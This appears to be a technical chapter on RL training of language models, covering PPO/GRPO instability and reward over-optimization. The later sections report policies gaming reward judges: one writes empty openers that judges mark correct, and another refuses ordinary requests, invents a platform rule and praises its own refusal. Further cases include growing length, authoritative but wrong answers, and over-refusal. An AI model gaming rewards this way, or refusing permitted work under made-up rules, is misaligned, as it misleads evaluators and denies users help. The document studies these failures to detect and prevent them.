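Here $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ is the generator's probability and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the trainer's, both before the round's updates. If the generator assigns a token a probability of 0.010 and the trainer assigns it 0.015, the generator samples it too rarely, so the token gets a weight of 1.5. If the trainer assigns it 0.030, the cap reduces the weight from 3 to 2. The cap stops a few tokens from dominating the update, but leaves large gaps only partly corrected. PPO's own ratio then measures how far the policy has moved since the start of the round.

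Running both programs at the same precision narrows the gap at its source. Chen and colleagues used the correction by default, but entropy still surged in their 8-bit GRPO runs, which broke down after about 100 steps. A small but growing share of the answers were garbled. Only 6.64% of the garbled answers had positive advantages, so training should have suppressed them.

Rounding errors can cause clipping to stop PPO from lowering a bad token's probability. The errors in the old and new probabilities compound when the software divides one by the other, which made the error in the ratio 1.7 to 2.9 times as large as the error in a single probability. If a bad token's true ratio is 0.85, rounding can turn it into 0.79. That is below the lower clipping limit, so the software removes the token's gradient as if its probability had already been reduced enough. In the later stages of training, about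 70% of the wrongly clipped tokens were at this limit, and nearly 90% of those came from high-entropy answers.

Relaxing the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.6 stopped the surge but lowered rewards and shortened answers. Chen and colleagues' final method recomputes the probabilities in 16 bits every 20 steps and adjusts both limits so that clipping affects about the same share of bad tokens as it would at full precision. Their experiments had no critic, but the failure requires only a clipped ratio and negative advantages, and PPO has both.

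If a run collapses soon after a team speeds up generation, the easiest test is to score a sample of recent answers with both the generation and training programs and compare the probabilities token by token.

### Collapses without a critic

Methods other than PPO can also be unstable. Besides the 8-bit runs, ordinary GRPO collapsed in the maths experiments by Hou and colleagues, and the performance of critic-free methods declined in the single-answer runs by Shen and colleagues.

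Verma describes failures from small-budget training with GRPO and related methods. One search agent's entropy collapsed at step 30. Attempts to restore it made entropy explode, and raising the upper clipping limit was not enough on its own. Verma also notes that the DAPO paper briefly mentions a plain GRPO baseline that collapsed.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, are especially unstable under GRPO. Limiting each token's ratio can make these models collapse. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, avoids this by computing one ratio for the whole answer.

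Dropping the critic, as GRPO does, removes the problems of bad critic initialization, fading targets and noisy critic updates. But GRPO still has PPO's clipping and the mismatch between programs. When a PPO run collapses, a team should therefore check the clipping and the software before replacing the critic with group averages, which requires extra samples and may reproduce the same collapse.

### Signs, likely causes and first fixes

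The signs below are easiest to see in a log that records at each step the entropy, answer length, share of cut-off answers, KL divergence, share of clipped tokens, and the critic's explained variance against observed rewards.

| Sign | Likely cause | First fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers shorten in the first updates and accuracy falls | The critic started from a reward model and undervalues unfinished text | Freeze the policy and train the critic on its answers for 15 to 100 steps |
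| Explained variance is near 1 but training is unstable | The critic's targets contain its own predictions | Use λ = 1 for the critic's targets |
| The critic predicts impossible rewards | Its output has no limits | Bound the output to the reward range |
| Finished answers improve while more answers reach the length limit | The critic never sees cut-off answers | Keep them in the critic's training and filter only the policy's updates |
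| The critic's gradients and explained variance swing sharply | Prompts with noisy rewards dominate its updates | Divide each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards |
| Accuracy on new problems falls once the training reward is near its maximum | Normalization enlarges tiny advantages | Use raw advantages with a fixed reward scale |
| Entropy falls towards zero and answers become alike | Clipping holds back rare tokens | Raise the upper limit to 0.28, or limit the change in probability as DPPO does |
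| Entropy surges and garbled text appears | Rounding errors trigger clipping on bad tokens | Repeat some steps in 16 bits, then adjust the clipping limits |
| Ratios differ from 1 before the first update of a round | Dropout is on, or the old probabilities come from the generation program | Turn off dropout, recompute the probabilities in the trainer and add the capped weight |
| Reward rises along with KL divergence and length, but judges see no improvement | The policy is exploiting the reward model | Return to an earlier checkpoint and raise β |

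## Checking that a rising reward is a real improvement

A PPO run can be stable and still make the model worse. PPO makes any answer that the reward model scores highly more likely, including answers it overrates, so past some point the score can keep rising while the answers deteriorate. This is called over-optimization. It differs from a training collapse, in which PPO fails to raise the reward and fixing the critic, the clipping or the software can help. When the reward is already rising, the same fixes may only lead the policy to the reward model's errors sooner. The summarizers that ran words together in the experiments by Huang and colleagues were over-optimized.

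The training reward rises in both good and bad runs, so detecting over-optimization requires a second measure of quality that training does not optimize.

### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimization with human judges would take thousands of labels at many points in many runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model instead and treating its scores as the true reward. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels and ran PPO against them. Most runs used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and no KL penalty.

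The small reward model's score kept climbing, while the large model's score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, the large model's score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the runs. The formula doesn't hold for the first few steps, because its slope at $d = 0$ is infinite. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

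$$d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\, d^*$$

With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the curve looks like this:

| $d$ | KL divergence | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |

In this example, stopping somewhat late loses little of the reward. The policy still has about 90% of the peak reward at twice the best divergence, but it has lost the whole gain at seven times that divergence.

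Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Among answers that score one point above average, the true reward is then above average by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the noise has a third of the true reward's variance, three-quarters of any gain in the score is real, however high the score goes. The true reward falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better within the range of lengths that labellers saw, but the reward model might keep favouring longer answers beyond that range, where they are no longer better. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind cause most of the decline in true reward.

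A flawed score does not always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every true reward makes the scores wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged, so optimizing them does no harm. Other errors can make quality fall from the start, so a team has to measure how quality changes as the reward rises in its own training.

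### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ stayed about the same. In the example, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the peak true reward from 1.36 to 1.79 and move the peak from a divergence of 7.4 to 20.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. One pass over four times as many labels raised the true reward substantially, but four passes over the original labels made no difference to it.

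Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of label count. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain from $M$ comparisons at a KL divergence of $K$ is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

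Here $p$ is the chance that a labelled answer is relevant to a new prompt. The $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$. More labels therefore raise the maximum gain very slowly. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels raises it by about 12%.

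The test of this prediction used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak reward followed the predicted curve closely, though a plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest reward model. The optimization methods were picking the best of many samples and reweighting those samples, so the result still needs testing with PPO.

A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher true reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at nearly the same divergence from the initial policy.

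Raising the KL penalty did not improve the trade-off between true reward and divergence from the initial policy in these experiments. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the small reward model's score but left the true reward unchanged. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much as early stopping would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their PPO settings.

### What the stand-in leaves out

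In these experiments, the large reward model's scores are correct by definition. Human labels can differ from what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. If labellers reward answers for sounding right, a held-out reward model trained on the same people's labels will also give those answers high scores, and both curves will rise together.

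The large and small models were also both versions of GPT-3, so their errors may have been more alike than those of a reward model and a person. Another team therefore can't use the divergence at which the curve peaked in these runs to decide when to stop. The shape of the curve and the benefit of larger reward models are more likely to hold in other runs.

### Length, flattery and confident style

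Policies exploit length more often than any other feature, as in the AlpacaFarm and customer-service runs. This exploit generalizes easily to new questions because a policy can lengthen any answer. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that when a judge rewarded long answers, the trained model also gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs they checked.

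Training can make a model's answers sound more authoritative while making them less accurate. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained with GRPO whose answers grew by 86 words and came to include more citations and legal jargon. On 320 held-out questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right, a loss of 43 percentage points. Accuracy on a smaller test fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. Many training programs log the average per token, and if this one did, the total divergence for a 500-token answer would have been about 3.6. Comparing divergences between runs therefore requires knowing whether each log reports the average per token or the total per answer.

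Flattery is harder to measure, because a second judge trained on similar human labels may reward it too. A team can test for it by asking the same question several times, changing only the opinion the user expresses, and counting how often the model's answer changes to match that opinion.

### Judges that reward empty answers

Using a language model as the judge adds another weakness, because text in the answer can influence the judge as an instruction or a cue. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a run in which the policy ended up writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step," which the judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, consistently marked as correct. Even a lone colon could earn a reward. Fine-tuning judges on examples of such empty answers made them much more resistant.

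*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring. The policy earned high scores from both this judge and the held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b. But in all 100 answers the researchers inspected, the policy refused an ordinary request, invented a platform rule forbidding the request, added a marker for the end of the response, and then wrote a note praising the refusal.

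The trick still worked after the held-out judge's instructions were rewritten to target it. The policy also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. A held-out judge can therefore share the training judge's weakness even when it is much larger and comes from another company. Reading a few dozen answers would have exposed the problem.

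Rubrics reduce some of these failures but leave others. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical and science questions. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both against three frontier models from different companies. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met and measured the share that all three frontier models rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

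Even correct use of the rubric did not guarantee better answers. After medical training with the strong judge, the frontier models chose the trained model over the original on 85.8% of prompts when they followed the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, so adding material raised the reward more than avoiding mistakes did.

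### Whether PPO is worse than its rivals

DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarizers of three sizes with DPO and two related offline methods, using seven values of $\beta$. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With a low $\beta$, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass over the data. Gao and colleagues' formula also fitted these curves, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well.

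The smallest model (1 billion parameters) got worse almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for length did not remove the problem, so length was not the only feature involved. Neither the DPO loss nor accuracy at picking the preferred answer predicted the win rate, so an offline run needs an outside check as much as a PPO run does.

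Tang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in both online and offline training. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) hypothesizes that offline methods are more vulnerable because they constrain the policy only on previously collected answers.

Critic-free online methods face the same reward model as PPO. The legal, rubric and refusal cases above all used GRPO.

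Gao and colleagues' comparison of PPO with best-of-$n$ sampling is the best direct evidence on whether PPO is worse or just stronger. PPO looks inefficient when plotted against divergence, because it moved much further from the starting policy for the same improvement. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of only about 5.9. When plotted against the small reward model's score instead, the two methods looked similar, and PPO reached a higher peak in true reward. PPO therefore behaved like a stronger optimizer, which can gain more but can also continue past the point where true reward starts to fall. A fair comparison uses each method's best checkpoint, as measured by a judge that neither method trained on.

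### Held-out judges and human checks

Before training starts, a team should set aside prompts and choose a second judge from a different model family. During the run, the team can score saved checkpoints on those prompts with both judges and plot the results against divergence. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, reports a medical run in which the held-out score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, while the training score kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the policy was worse than at step 240.

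People should then compare a few checkpoints with the starting model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. Estimating a win rate near 50% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 comparisons. At $1 to $10 each, these cost $385 to $3,850 per checkpoint. Comparing answers of similar length helps separate quality from length.

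Results should be broken down by type of question, because averages can look normal even when a model has become much worse at one type. Yue and Vance trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a strict judge's verdicts as the reward. The judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had got right before training. Its overall accuracy and refusal rate looked normal. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused.

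### When to stop

When a held-out score starts to fall, the simplest response is to keep the checkpoint from its peak. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Someone watching only the training judge's score would have had no reason to stop. The highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, so a team should report the chosen checkpoint's result on fresh prompts.

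Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that doesn't require a second judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This drop in probability shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, the drop reached its minimum within 100 steps of when the frontier models' score peaked. Each setting had only one training run, and the method requires a written rubric, so it can't monitor an ordinary reward model.

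Raising $\beta$ is a less reliable safeguard. In the experiments with judges that did not reason, a KL penalty failed to prevent gaming.

### Combining reward models

Several reward models can expose one another's mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same labels with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

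$$R = \text{mean}(R_i) - \lambda\, \text{Var}(R_i)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty and has nothing to do with GAE. Suppose one answer scores 2 from all five models, while another scores 1 from four of them and 7 from the fifth. The average favours the second answer, 2.2 to 2. The lowest score favours the first, 2 to 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty cuts the second answer's reward to -0.68.

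"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tested PPO on a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model providing the true scores and 25% of the preference labels flipped. Using the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, or penalizing disagreement among them, reduced over-optimization. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without a noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

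Five frozen reward models of 8 billion parameters take 80 GB of memory in total, compared with 16 GB for one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by putting three scoring layers on one shared model. This setup did about as well under PPO as three separate models.

Ensembles catch only the mistakes on which their members disagree. Yue and Vance combined five judges by majority vote, but the vote still removed 85% to 95% of the former-state capitals from the trained models' answers. When one judge wrongly rejected an answer, at least two of three others usually rejected it too, even though all four came from different labs.

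### Refreshing the labels

Because reward models go stale as the policy changes, a team can pause, collect labels on current answers and retrain. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Splitting a run into $k$ equal rounds then raises the final true reward by

$$b\, d \log k$$

In the worked example, a total distance of 2.72 gives a reward of 1.36 with one reward model, 2.30 with two rounds and 3.24 with four. These figures are optimistic because the formula must fail when rounds become very short. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites experiments by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining on fresh feedback slowed over-optimization, but each round helped less than the one before.
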